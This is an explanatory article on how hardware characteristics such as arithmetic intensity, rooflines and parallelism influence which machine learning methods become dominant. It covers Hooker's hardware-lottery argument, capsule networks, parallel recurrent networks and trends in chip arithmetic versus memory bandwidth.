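# Hardware fit and which machine learning methods become dominant

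## What it means for a method to suit the hardware

Computer chips do some kinds of calculation far faster than others, and some researchers argue that certain machine learning methods became dominant partly because they ran well on the hardware of their day. The two standard examples are deep neural networks and the transformer. Deep neural networks became dominant in image recognition after researchers began running them on graphics chips. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models, trains quickly because a chip can process all the words of a text at once.

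If hardware predictably affects which methods become dominant, forecasters can use long-run trends in chips to help predict which AI methods come next. If the effect is accidental, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, extrapolating from past progress may give a wrong forecast. Both cases depend on what it means for a method to "run well", which computer architects define fairly exactly.

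### Chips, memory and kernels

Large machine learning models run on accelerators, chips built for fast parallel arithmetic. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses the example of the A100, which has 108 processors that share 80 gigabytes of memory and each run many streams of instructions. When one stream waits for a result, the processor switches to another. A program therefore needs far more streams than the chip has processors, or much of the chip sits idle.

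Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) has a narrower purpose. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, defines it as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. The core contains a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. In the talk *ML*, Jouppi (2024), one of the TPU's designers, said that the original grid was 256 by 256 and reused each fetched number more than 100 times.

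Engineers rate these chips by peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Peak arithmetic speed is measured in FLOPs per second, where a FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Programmers use the chip through kernels, which are low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and usually suit one type of chip.

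### The roofline model

Whether a program comes near peak speed depends first on how much arithmetic it does with each byte it fetches. This ratio, FLOPs divided by bytes moved, is the program's arithmetic intensity. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, turned it into a simple bound in 2008:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

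On a graph of speed against intensity, the bound rises in a straight slope and then goes flat, like a roof. A program under the slope is memory-bound: the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. A program under the flat part is compute-bound. (Williams and colleagues preferred the term "operational intensity", because they counted only traffic to main memory and left out traffic to the small caches on the chip. Machine learning writers mostly use the two terms interchangeably.)

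The corner of the roof matters most for comparing methods. Williams and colleagues compared a two-core AMD processor with its four-core successor, which had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth. The corner moved from about 1 FLOP per byte to 4.4. Without any changes to the programs, one with an intensity above 4.4 ran four times as fast on the new chip while one below 1 gained nothing, so their relative merits shifted.

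Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Multiplying two N×N matrices takes about 2N³ FLOPs, because each of the N² entries in the result takes N multiplications and about N additions. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3 × 2N² = 6N² bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 2N³ ÷ 6N², or N/3 FLOPs per byte, which grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying an N×N matrix by a vector, however, takes about 2N² FLOPs and moves slightly more than 2N² bytes. The intensity stays just under 1 however large N becomes, because each weight read from memory is used in only one multiplication and one addition.

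NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion dense 16-bit FLOPs per second and 19.2 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. The ratio puts the corner of the roof at about 208 FLOPs per byte. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes N/3 FLOPs per byte, so it passes that point when N exceeds roughly 625. At N = 8,192, the arithmetic takes about 275 microseconds and the data movement 21, so the multipliers stay busy. Multiplying a matrix of the same size by a vector takes 7 microseconds of loading and 0.03 microseconds of arithmetic, which leaves nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

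The table applies the Rubin figures to some operations whose intensities come from the NVIDIA guide and from NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*.

| Operation (16-bit numbers) | FLOPs per byte | Ceiling, as a share of Rubin's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8,192×8,192 matrices | 2,730 | 100% |
| Network layer, 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 512 examples at once | 315 | 100% |
| The same layer, one example | 1 | 0.5% |
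| Setting negative numbers to zero (the "ReLU" step between layers) | 0.25 | 0.1% |

The two middle rows describe the same layer doing the same arithmetic for each example, but with different numbers of examples processed together. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives the general rule that when a weight matrix is large, the intensity of the multiplication is roughly the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pass through it at once. A TPU v5e needs about 240 tokens to become compute-bound, and NVIDIA's older H100 needs about 298.

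These figures are ceilings, and according to the textbook an H100 usually reaches 80–85% of its advertised peak and a TPU closer to 95%. The break-even point also depends on the number format. Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic more than four times as fast as 16-bit, but the bytes per number only halve, so the break-even N rises to about 1,370. Links between chips also have rooflines, which are often stricter. In one example from the textbook, two TPUs that split a multiplication between them stay busy only if the dimension they split is larger than 8,755.

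Small changes in a matrix's shape can also greatly affect running time. NVIDIA describes a matrix multiplication on an A100 that divides into exactly 108 blocks, one for each processor. Widening one matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544 adds nine blocks, so the chip has to make a second pass with most of its processors idle, and the running time roughly doubles.

### Sequential and parallel computation

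A program can also fall far below the roofline because too little of its work is ready to run at the same time. NVIDIA gives the example of a single stream of instructions that reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. Its intensity of 1,000 operations per byte puts it well within the compute-bound range, but almost all of the chip is idle because one stream can use only a tiny part of it.

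Recurrent networks have this problem because they read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. The best-known kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997. If x_t is the token at position t and h_t is the state after reading it, then h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), so the network cannot begin step t before it has finished step t−1. A text of T tokens therefore takes T sequential steps, however many processors are available.

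A transformer replaces the chain with attention. For each position in the text, an attention layer scores how relevant the other positions are and takes a weighted average of their contents. Computing the result for one position doesn't require the result for any other position in the same layer, so the chip can work on all of them together. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, shows that the number of sequential operations grows in proportion to the length of the text in a recurrent layer but is constant in an attention layer. A transformer still has to run its layers in order, but the number of layers does not depend on the length of the text.

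The time a layer spends waiting for earlier steps to finish is separate from the amount of arithmetic it does. For a text of n tokens and vectors of d numbers, Vaswani and colleagues gave the arithmetic in an attention layer as proportional to n²d and that in a recurrent layer as proportional to nd². Attention therefore needs less arithmetic only when n is smaller than d. At 2,048 tokens and their base model's d of 512, the attention layer does roughly four times as much arithmetic, but on a parallel chip it may well finish sooner.

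Dependence between steps also lowers arithmetic intensity. Suppose a batch holds 16 texts of 4,096 tokens. A transformer layer can multiply its weight matrix by all 65,536 token vectors in one operation. A recurrent layer can do the same for the part of its calculation that involves only the inputs, but the part that involves the state takes 4,096 successive steps, each multiplying the weights by only 16 vectors. That part has an intensity of about 16 FLOPs per byte, which limits it to under 8% of a Rubin's peak. Programmers can raise the intensity by processing more texts together, although Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits this when texts are long. Programmers can also write a kernel that keeps the weights on the chip between steps, where the break-even intensity is lower. For the V100, an older GPU, NVIDIA puts it at 40 FLOPs per byte for data in the on-chip cache and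 139 for data in main memory.

The transformer's advantages described so far apply to training, when the whole text already exists. As Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, each new token in generated text depends on the one before it, so a transformer serving one user multiplies its weights by a single vector at a time. This is the worst case in the roofline calculation for a matrix. Operators recover some speed by serving many users together. Google now sells separate chips for training and serving. Based on the specifications in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), the training chip has about 1,930 peak 4-bit FLOPs for each byte per second of bandwidth, and the serving chip has about 1,170. Whether transformers suit GPUs therefore depends on the job and the GPU.

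Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* that training a general recurrent network on language still generally means processing one token at a time, but that restricted designs such as Mamba avoid this. Mamba updates its state by a linear rule, so a chip can merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover T steps in about log₂ T rounds, or 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens. Restricting the network to linear updates probably limits what it can compute.

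In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) extended the trick to nonlinear networks. Their program guesses all the states at once and corrects the guesses with Newton's method. Each correction is a linear problem that the chip can solve by merging. Three corrections were enough in their experiments, and the program ran up to 665 times as fast as naive step-by-step execution. To make the method practical, they had to simplify the LSTM and the GRU, a related design, so that the components of the state no longer mix inside the recurrent unit.

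Even so, their 7-billion-parameter networks reached perplexities (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 9.16 and 9.19, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size. On a test of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, single-layer versions scored 100%, while a transformer layer and a Mamba2 layer did little better than chance. The large networks borrowed some components from Mamba, so they were not purely the 1997 design. But better software had turned a very poor fit into a competitive one on the same chips, so how well a method suits the hardware depends partly on how much effort programmers have put into it.

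### Progress per dollar

Suiting the chip is worth something only if it leads to better results for the money. A simple identity keeps the parts separate:

effective progress per dollar = peak FLOPs per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency per FLOP

Peak FLOPs per dollar depends on chip design, manufacturing and prices. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a program achieves. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a method gets from each FLOP. Researchers usually measure it by the FLOPs needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that needs a quarter as many FLOPs as a baseline has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Hardware fit here means a method's utilisation compared with that of its rivals on the same chip.

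For language models the usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens processed per second times the FLOPs the model requires per token, divided by the chip's peak FLOPs per second. Published values vary widely. Google reported 46% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on 6,144 of its TPUs, and 32–39% for a family of models on NVIDIA's A100. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on NVIDIA's B300, or 18% counting the slow periods after restarts. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% for a model that ranks videos for recommendation. Such models mostly look up entries in large tables and do little arithmetic on them. The figures come from different chips and somewhat different accounting, which could explain a gap of a few points but not the gap between tens of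 percent and about one percent.

Large differences in utilisation can determine which of two methods does better. When both run on the same chip, they get the same peak FLOPs per dollar. If one runs at 40% utilisation and the other at 2%, the second has to be 20 times as efficient per FLOP to match the first. A researcher testing a new idea on a fixed budget might therefore conclude that the idea is bad when it only runs slowly on that chip.

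The comparison can reverse on a different chip. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, running on recent TPUs. The model splits its attention calculation into pieces 64 numbers wide, a common choice for GPUs. The TPU's grid is 256 wide, so the chip fills the rest with zeros and spends cycles multiplying them. Special kernels recover part of the loss, but changing the width would require retraining the model. Google sells TPUs and so has an incentive to blame the model, but the mismatch in sizes is clear.

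Designers often give up some utilisation for a larger gain elsewhere. Many recent language models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only a fraction of their weights for each token. Google Cloud notes that this makes it harder to use a chip's full arithmetic speed. However, the model needs fewer FLOPs for the same quality, so the product of the factors rises even as utilisation falls. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this trade deliberately in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*. They benchmarked 1,942 candidate language models on a small NVIDIA chip for robots and vehicles, trained 170 of them, and used a roofline model to predict speed. The design they chose had 19% lower perplexity than an existing half-billion-parameter model with the same response time. All the candidates had similar designs, so the result is evidence of how hardware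 affects design within a family of models, but much weaker evidence of how it might affect the choice between families.

In published results, these factors are harder to separate than the identity suggests. Vaswani and colleagues reported that their large transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation after 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training, while Google's earlier LSTM-based system scored 24.6 with the same number of FLOPs. Some of this apparent gain in algorithmic efficiency may be better utilisation, because the transformer's FLOPs were estimated from chip-time, not counted. The transformer trained for three and a half days on eight P100 chips, and spreading the FLOPs over that time gives about 9.5 trillion per second per chip, close to the P100's full rated speed in 32-bit arithmetic. A method that kept the chips busier would finish training sooner, so it would be credited with fewer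 FLOPs even if it performed just as many operations.

### Three things to forecast

A forecaster may want to know which method will become dominant next, when it will take over, or how fast overall performance will grow. Hardware fit is much more relevant to some of these questions than to others.

Hardware fit is most useful for predicting which method comes next, but even then the prediction tends to be broad. Jouppi recalls that when Google's engineers were designing TPUs, they did not know what models would look like in two to eight years, only that tensor mathematics (arithmetic on large arrays of numbers) would underlie them. Jouppi had also proposed wiring the convolution operation used in image recognition directly into the chip. The idea was dropped after a day because convolutions kept changing size, and within a couple of years image recognition was a small part of the workload.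 The engineers were right about tensor mathematics, but it underlies convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers alike, so no one could have used it to predict which of them would win.

Hardware fit is less useful for predicting timing. A chip may suit a method for years before anyone works out how to run the method on it. The parallel merging procedure that Danieli and colleagues used dates from the 1980s, the LSTM from 1997, and NVIDIA's first GPUs for general-purpose programming from 2006, but nonlinear recurrent networks with billions of parameters were not trained in parallel until 2025. A forecaster who correctly judged in 2010 that GPUs could train such networks quickly would have had no good way to predict when that would happen.

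Better hardware fit can raise overall performance only by a limited amount, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A field that moves from a method running at 10% utilisation to one running at 40% gets a one-time fourfold gain. If FLOPs per dollar and algorithmic efficiency together were doubling performance every year, the switch would be worth two years of ordinary progress, and growth would then continue at the rate set by those two factors. Sustained growth has to come from cheaper arithmetic or from methods that get more out of each operation. A forecaster could in principle extend both trends accurately for a decade without knowing which architecture would be in use at the end.

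## The view that hardware picks winners by accident

The best-known statement of this view is *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay Hooker wrote at Google Brain and later published in *Communications of the ACM*. Hooker defines a hardware lottery as a case in which a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives. The definition combines a claim about causes (fit decided the outcome) with a claim about merit (the winner did not win by being better), and evidence about causes is much easier to find.

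The word "lottery" also implies that the hardware came about for reasons unrelated to the ideas that ran on it. Hooker attributes this to chip designers and machine learning researchers having little to do with each other for decades. General-purpose processors improved so predictably that a company could expect the next ordinary processor to overtake any specialised chip it built. A new chip also took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. Researchers could not influence any of this, so they treated hardware as fixed and tried their ideas on whatever machines they could get.

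### One missing condition

Hooker borrows the "Anna Karenina principle" from the first line of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A new idea may need a sound algorithm, enough data, usable software and fast enough hardware, and it fails if any one of them is missing.

If this is right, an idea's failure may be only weak evidence that it was bad. Suppose that 20% of new ideas are good, that bad ideas always fail, and that good ideas succeed only if they also suit the hardware. If 90% of ideas suit the hardware, a failed idea has about a 2% chance of being good. If only 30% do, the chance is about 15%, not far below the original 20%.

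Hooker's earliest example is the analytical engine, a machine Charles Babbage designed in 1837 that could in theory have carried out any computation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. Hooker sees no continuous path from Babbage's work to modern computing. Others had to rediscover the stored program and conditional branching about a century later, when engineers could build computers from vacuum tubes, which were already widely used in radio and radar.

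The main example is what Hooker calls the "lost decades" of neural networks. By her dating, researchers invented backpropagation (the standard way to work out how each weight in a network should change) in 1963, then reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks existed by 1982, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation. Most of the field did not consider deep networks promising until the 2010s.

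Hooker blames the delay largely on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They ran instructions more or less one at a time and fetched data through a single channel to memory, which made large matrix multiplications slow. Some researchers argued in the early 1980s that neural networks would need massive parallelism. But the designers of the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985, had logic programming in mind, and the makers of neural network chips in the 1990s had no consumer market to fund new versions. Video games eventually created a consumer market for graphics chips, and in the 2000s researchers found that these chips were also good at multiplying matrices.

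Hooker overstates the case in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. Hooker also mentions a 2012 Google project that trained a network to recognise cats on 16,000 CPU cores, and a 2013 project that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. CPUs could do the job, but few research groups could afford enough of them. That weaker claim is enough for Hooker's argument, because an idea that almost nobody can afford to test will probably look like a failure.

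Programming languages can have a similar effect, which Hooker calls a software lottery. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in Lisp or Prolog, which handle logical expressions well. These languages suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules for a program to reason with. Neural network researchers had no obvious language until Matlab in 1992, and most used low-level languages such as C++. Good tools arrived only in the 2000s, with Lush and then Torch. Hooker concludes that the long popularity of symbolic AI "cannot easily be seen as independent" of this fit.

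The fit between Lisp and symbolic AI is less of an accident than the other examples. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, designed Lisp in the late 1950s for symbolic work, a method researchers had already chosen. Lisp may have kept symbolic AI popular for longer, but it can't explain why researchers began with symbolic methods.

### Fast and slow lanes

Companies now design accelerators to suit neural networks, so that fit is no longer accidental. Hooker is more worried about whatever comes next. A chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than about three years, so designers choose workloads that already have a market. It is still largely luck whether a chip suits an idea that nobody had thought of when the chip was designed.

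Hooker draws here on a 2018 paper by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth about the decline of general-purpose computing. They argue that for decades nearly everyone bought the same kind of processor, and their combined spending paid for better processors, which attracted more users. When large groups of users such as deep learning companies move to specialised chips, their spending no longer funds general-purpose ones. General-purpose chips then improve more slowly, which gives other users a reason to leave as well. Applications with enough demand to justify their own chips end up in a fast lane, while the rest are stuck in a slow lane with processors that barely improve.

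The cost of developing a chip largely determines who gets into the fast lane. A development cost of $50 million, which is within Hooker's range, adds $50 to each chip if the company sells a million of them and $50,000 if it sells a thousand. The gap between the lanes also compounds. If speed per dollar doubled every two years in the fast lane and every five years in the slow lane, then after ten years it would be 32 times as high in the fast lane and 4 times as high in the slow lane. A slow-lane method that started out as equally good value would need to become eight times as efficient to keep up.

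This argument applies most clearly to established applications such as databases or weather models, which may never have enough buyers for a chip of their own. A new machine learning idea doesn't need its own chip if it runs tolerably on a GPU, and GPUs can run a wide range of parallel programs. The idea's disadvantage then depends on how much slower it runs than the methods the chip's designers had in mind.

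### Capsule networks

Hooker's example of a recent idea with this problem is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2017. They wanted to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as poor handling of rotated objects. An ordinary convolutional network outputs single numbers that represent the presence of a feature, while a capsule outputs a vector that represents the presence of an entity (Nair, 2021, *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*). Each capsule predicts what the capsules in the next layer should output. A procedure called routing by agreement then strengthens the connections whose predictions match, usually over several rounds for each image.

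In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), the Google researchers Barham and Isard argued that accelerators encourage engineers to tune a few large kernels very heavily, which makes unusual research ideas harder to explore. They had run into trouble with one operation in capsule networks, the convolutional capsule layer. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and adds up products of single numbers. The capsule version replaces those numbers with small vectors or matrices, which gives the program several more dimensions to organise.

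Barham and Isard found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on a CPU but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Even standard convolutions are hard to run fast on an accelerator, because the program has to schedule many small pieces of work. Engineers do this by hand for the most popular operations, which did not include convolutional capsules.

Compilers such as Tensor Comprehensions and PlaidML offered a way around the problem by generating new kernels automatically. They could handle only small fragments of code, and the kernels often ran far below peak speed. In a test on a conventional two-dimensional convolution, the generated kernel was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching. In another case Tensor Comprehensions beat a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full network may need many kernels. The kernels also have to arrange data in memory in compatible ways, and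 existing tools offered only a few arrangements, each chosen to suit one kernel in isolation.

The easiest and fastest solution Barham and Isard found was to build the capsule operation out of operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main machine learning frameworks, already supported. But the program then copied and rearranged about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed, which lowers the operation's arithmetic intensity. If all the extra data went through main memory, an operation with an intensity of 208 FLOPs per byte, just enough to keep a Rubin GPU busy, would drop to about 2 FLOPs per byte and could use at most 1% of the chip's peak speed.

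These figures show how hard the chips were to program for an unusual operation. They don't compare capsule networks with convolutional networks on the same budget, and the eightfold gap is for an ordinary convolution. They also reflect the software at least as much as the chips. Hooker writes that GPUs and TPUs are "overly optimized for matrix multiplies", whereas Barham and Isard attribute much of the problem to inflexible kernels and the compilers and languages built around them. Software is far easier to change than a chip. A Princeton project, Nair and Jiang's *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), had already used one of the same compilers to train a capsule network 2.2 times as fast. Nair and Jiang believed that theirs was the fastest version in PyTorch, which suggests that few people had yet put much work into speeding up capsule networks.

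Capsule networks never displaced convolutional networks, and slow kernels are probably not the whole reason. In the original 2017 paper, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs. Sabour and colleagues noted that ordinary convolutional networks had done about as well when first tried on it. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so a well-funded group could have tolerated a slow program if capsules had been clearly better. In 2021 Nair was still testing capsule networks on data sets chosen to be like MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but harder in specific ways.

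However, slow training meant fewer experiments with capsules, and convolutional networks had already had years of tuning. The slow kernels may therefore have caused some of the capsules' weak results. It is fairly clear that capsules never showed a large enough advantage on small problems to persuade anyone to develop good kernels.

### The argument since 2025

Recent versions of the argument are mostly about matrix multiplication and the transformer. Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the hardware lottery double-edged. Concentrating on methods that run well on existing chips can speed up progress, as it did when deep learning moved to GPUs. But in *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), he warns that chips designed around transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. This is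 a slightly odd example, because text diffusion models often contain transformers and process many tokens together, which accelerators do well.

Yazdanbakhsh and a colleague, Jan Wassenberg, developed the point in an essay for SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's group for computer architects. They describe a feedback loop in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. Researchers have learned to restate their problems as chains of matrix multiplications because that gives them immediate access to decades of work on compilers and chips. Nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be restated this way. They propose the fairly modest remedy of making existing accelerators more general and easier to program, much as NVIDIA once did with its graphics chips.

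The SIGARCH essay also sets out the opposing case. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the end, and deep networks have used it very well. On that view, deep learning won fairly, and ideas now compete on more equal terms because nearly everyone uses similar hardware. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg reply that the dominance of one approach could itself be the largest lottery effect, since researchers wouldn't notice which ideas were missing. That is possible, but if dominance counts as evidence of a lottery, the lottery view is hard to test, because the success of deep learning can never count against it.

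Hooker's more recent essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) lists some of the comparisons behind this argument. Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. If raw compute mattered less, methods that make poor use of accelerators would have a better chance. But all four of these models are transformers trained on accelerators, so the comparisons are evidence of how much researchers can still improve the established method. The smaller models are also newer, and a larger model trained with the same techniques might well have done better still.

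Llion Jones co-invented the transformer and is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *He Co-Invented the Transformer. Now* (2025), he and a colleague made a related argument, that the transformer might be trapping the industry in a "localized rut". In other words, the transformer may be a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the design mostly make it worse, so researchers stay with it even if a very different design would be better.

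Jones attributes the rut more to research culture than to chips. *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (Stellar Moments, 2026) reports that, at a conference in Munich in January 2026, he described the transformer as an engineering breakthrough rather than an architectural one and said that the next real breakthroughs would need research without a plan. A field could get stuck this way on any hardware, because improving a method that works is safer than starting again.

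Another of the transformer's inventors, Łukasz Kaiser, was billed to debate Jones at Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), a light-hearted event in San Francisco on 5 May. Jones's side also included Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI, two companies with alternatives to promote. The organisers planned to pick the winner with a "clapometer", so the result would reflect the audience's preferences more than the transformer's merits.

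### What a proven case would require

Hooker concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. This is a serious problem for the argument, because an idea that lost and ran badly was not necessarily better, and most bad ideas would fail even on chips designed for them. In the calculation about failed ideas, an idea starts with a 20% chance of being good. A poor fit could explain its failure and so leave that chance at about 15%, but could never raise it above 20%.

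Proving that a method won because it happened to fit the hardware would require a fair comparison with the losing method. Researchers would have to put similar effort into tuning both and then measure how many FLOPs each needs to reach the same performance, preferably at several sizes, since a method that works well in a small network may not in a large one. The proof would also require evidence that researchers gave up on the losing method because it was slow, not because its results were poor. Finally, the hardware would have to predate the winner's success, because if companies built the chips for a method that was already winning, the good fit is partly a result of that success.

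Among Hooker's examples, neural networks come closest to a natural experiment on whether hardware determines which method wins. Chipmakers improved GPUs for games, and neural networks, which had been struggling, then became dominant. However, data sets and training techniques also improved over the same decades. The case also shows a delay rather than a permanent loss. This difference matters to a forecaster because a permanent loss would change which method takes over, not just when.

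It is also hard to tell how common hardware lotteries are. Historians can most confidently identify the losing ideas that later succeeded on better hardware. An idea that never got suitable hardware leaves little evidence of how good it was, so the famous cases don't show whether many other good ideas lost this way or almost none did.

Hooker points to the human brain as a reason to think that better ideas may be waiting. It runs on about as much power as an electric shaver and needs far fewer labelled examples than a deep network. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, adds that the brain uses different structures for different jobs, while AI researchers use the transformer for text, images and sound alike. The brain is evidence that intelligence is possible with a very different design, but not that anyone has an algorithm that would beat deep networks if the right chip existed.

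The recurrent networks of Danieli and colleagues provide better evidence. They became competitive with a transformer once better software let them train in parallel, as one would expect if recurrent networks had lost mainly because they were slow. However, the networks that did well were simplified versions, redesigned to suit the hardware.

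## The view that hardware trends steer methods in a foreseeable direction

For decades, engineers measured steady changes in chips. Arithmetic speed grew much faster than the ability to move data, which increasingly favored methods that do a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data they move. If such trends continue, a forecaster may be able to predict what the next successful methods will have in common. Hooker, by contrast, treats the match between chips and methods as largely a matter of luck.

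### Cheap arithmetic and expensive data

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, expressed this view in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, saying that "the algorithms are following the hardware". In his account, deep learning took off roughly because hardware had become very efficient at arithmetic but not at moving data. Engineers can build a deep network out of matrix multiplications, which do about N³ operations on N² bytes. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that CPUs and GPUs hadn't suited deep learning especially well until companies began designing chips for it.

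Patel then asked what AI would look like if hardware had developed the other way, so that moving data took few resources and arithmetic took many. Dean said it would use far more lookups into very large memories. Shazeer guessed that it might look more like the AI of 20 years earlier, but wasn't sure.

Dean worked on a system of roughly this kind in 2007, when he helped Google's translation team with a language model that recorded how often each five-word sequence occurred in 2 trillion words of text. The program made about 100,000 lookups for each word it translated. Dean moved the table from disks into the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time per sentence from about 12 hours to about a tenth of a second. Easier data movement would have allowed bigger tables, but such a table has no entry for a sequence that was not in the text. Someone who knew that memory would become cheap could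 have predicted more lookups, but would still have had to discover a kind of lookup that worked well.

### Growing compute and general methods

Shazeer's argument is about the relative cost of two resources, while a better-known argument, from Sutton (2019), is about the total amount of compute. *The Bitter Lesson* claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation were the most effective by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. A researcher whose project lasts a few years treats compute as fixed, so they build in human knowledge, which helps at first but later gets in the way. Sutton's examples include chess and Go, where search and learning beat programs full of human strategy.

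Sutton's speech recognition example shows the limits of what his lesson can predict. In a 1970s competition, statistical methods called hidden Markov models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep networks later replaced such statistical methods. Both approaches learn from data and use a lot of computation, so someone who fully accepted the lesson in 1980 could have predicted that knowledge-based programs would lose, but not what would come after hidden Markov models. Sutton also chose his examples after he knew which methods had won.

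Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, and that steady gains required exponentially more computing power in all five fields. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more points in chess and 246 more in Go on the Elo scale of playing strength, and with three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate.

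These are correlations, and algorithms improved over the same years that computers got faster, so a regression on computing power counts any algorithmic progress that kept pace with compute as an effect of compute. For chess, the estimate leaves only 12% of the variation to be explained by other factors. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 processor, would have played at world-champion level several years before IBM's Deep Blue did with far more computing power. The estimates support the claim that compute matters a great deal for performance, but they don't measure whether it determined which method people used.

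### How fast the gap has grown

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, traced server hardware back to 1998 and found that peak arithmetic speed tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, those rates compound to increases of roughly 60,000, 100 and 30 times. An operation that did just enough arithmetic per byte of memory traffic to keep the arithmetic units busy at the start would have needed to do about 600 times as much per byte by the end.

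Other series show a smaller gap between growth in arithmetic speed and growth in memory bandwidth. *Machine Learning Trends*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years across 47 accelerators and memory bandwidth every 4 years. It counted a further tenfold gain from 16-bit numbers and dedicated matrix units separately, and this probably explains much of the difference from Gholami's figures. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compared NVIDIA chips in 64-bit arithmetic, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compared two recent generations in 16-bit arithmetic. The table adds the step from the H100 to Rubin, calculated from the specifications and break-even points given earlier.

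| Comparison | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Change in FLOPs per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hardware over 20 years (Gholami and colleagues) | 60,000× | 100× | 600× |
| Accelerators over 10 years, at the measured doubling times (Epoch AI) | 20× | 6× | 3.6× |
| NVIDIA GPUs, 64-bit, 2012–2022 (Ma and Patterson) | 80× | 17× | 4.7× |
| A100 to B200, 16-bit (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*) | 7× | 4× | 1.8× |
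| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 4× | 6× | 0.7× |

The last row goes against the trend in 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin reaches full speed at about 208 FLOPs per byte, while the H100 needs almost 300. NVIDIA put most of the added computing capacity into smaller number formats. With 8-bit numbers, Rubin needs about 910 FLOPs per byte, compared with roughly 600 for the H100. The gap is still widening, but only for models that can use the smaller formats.

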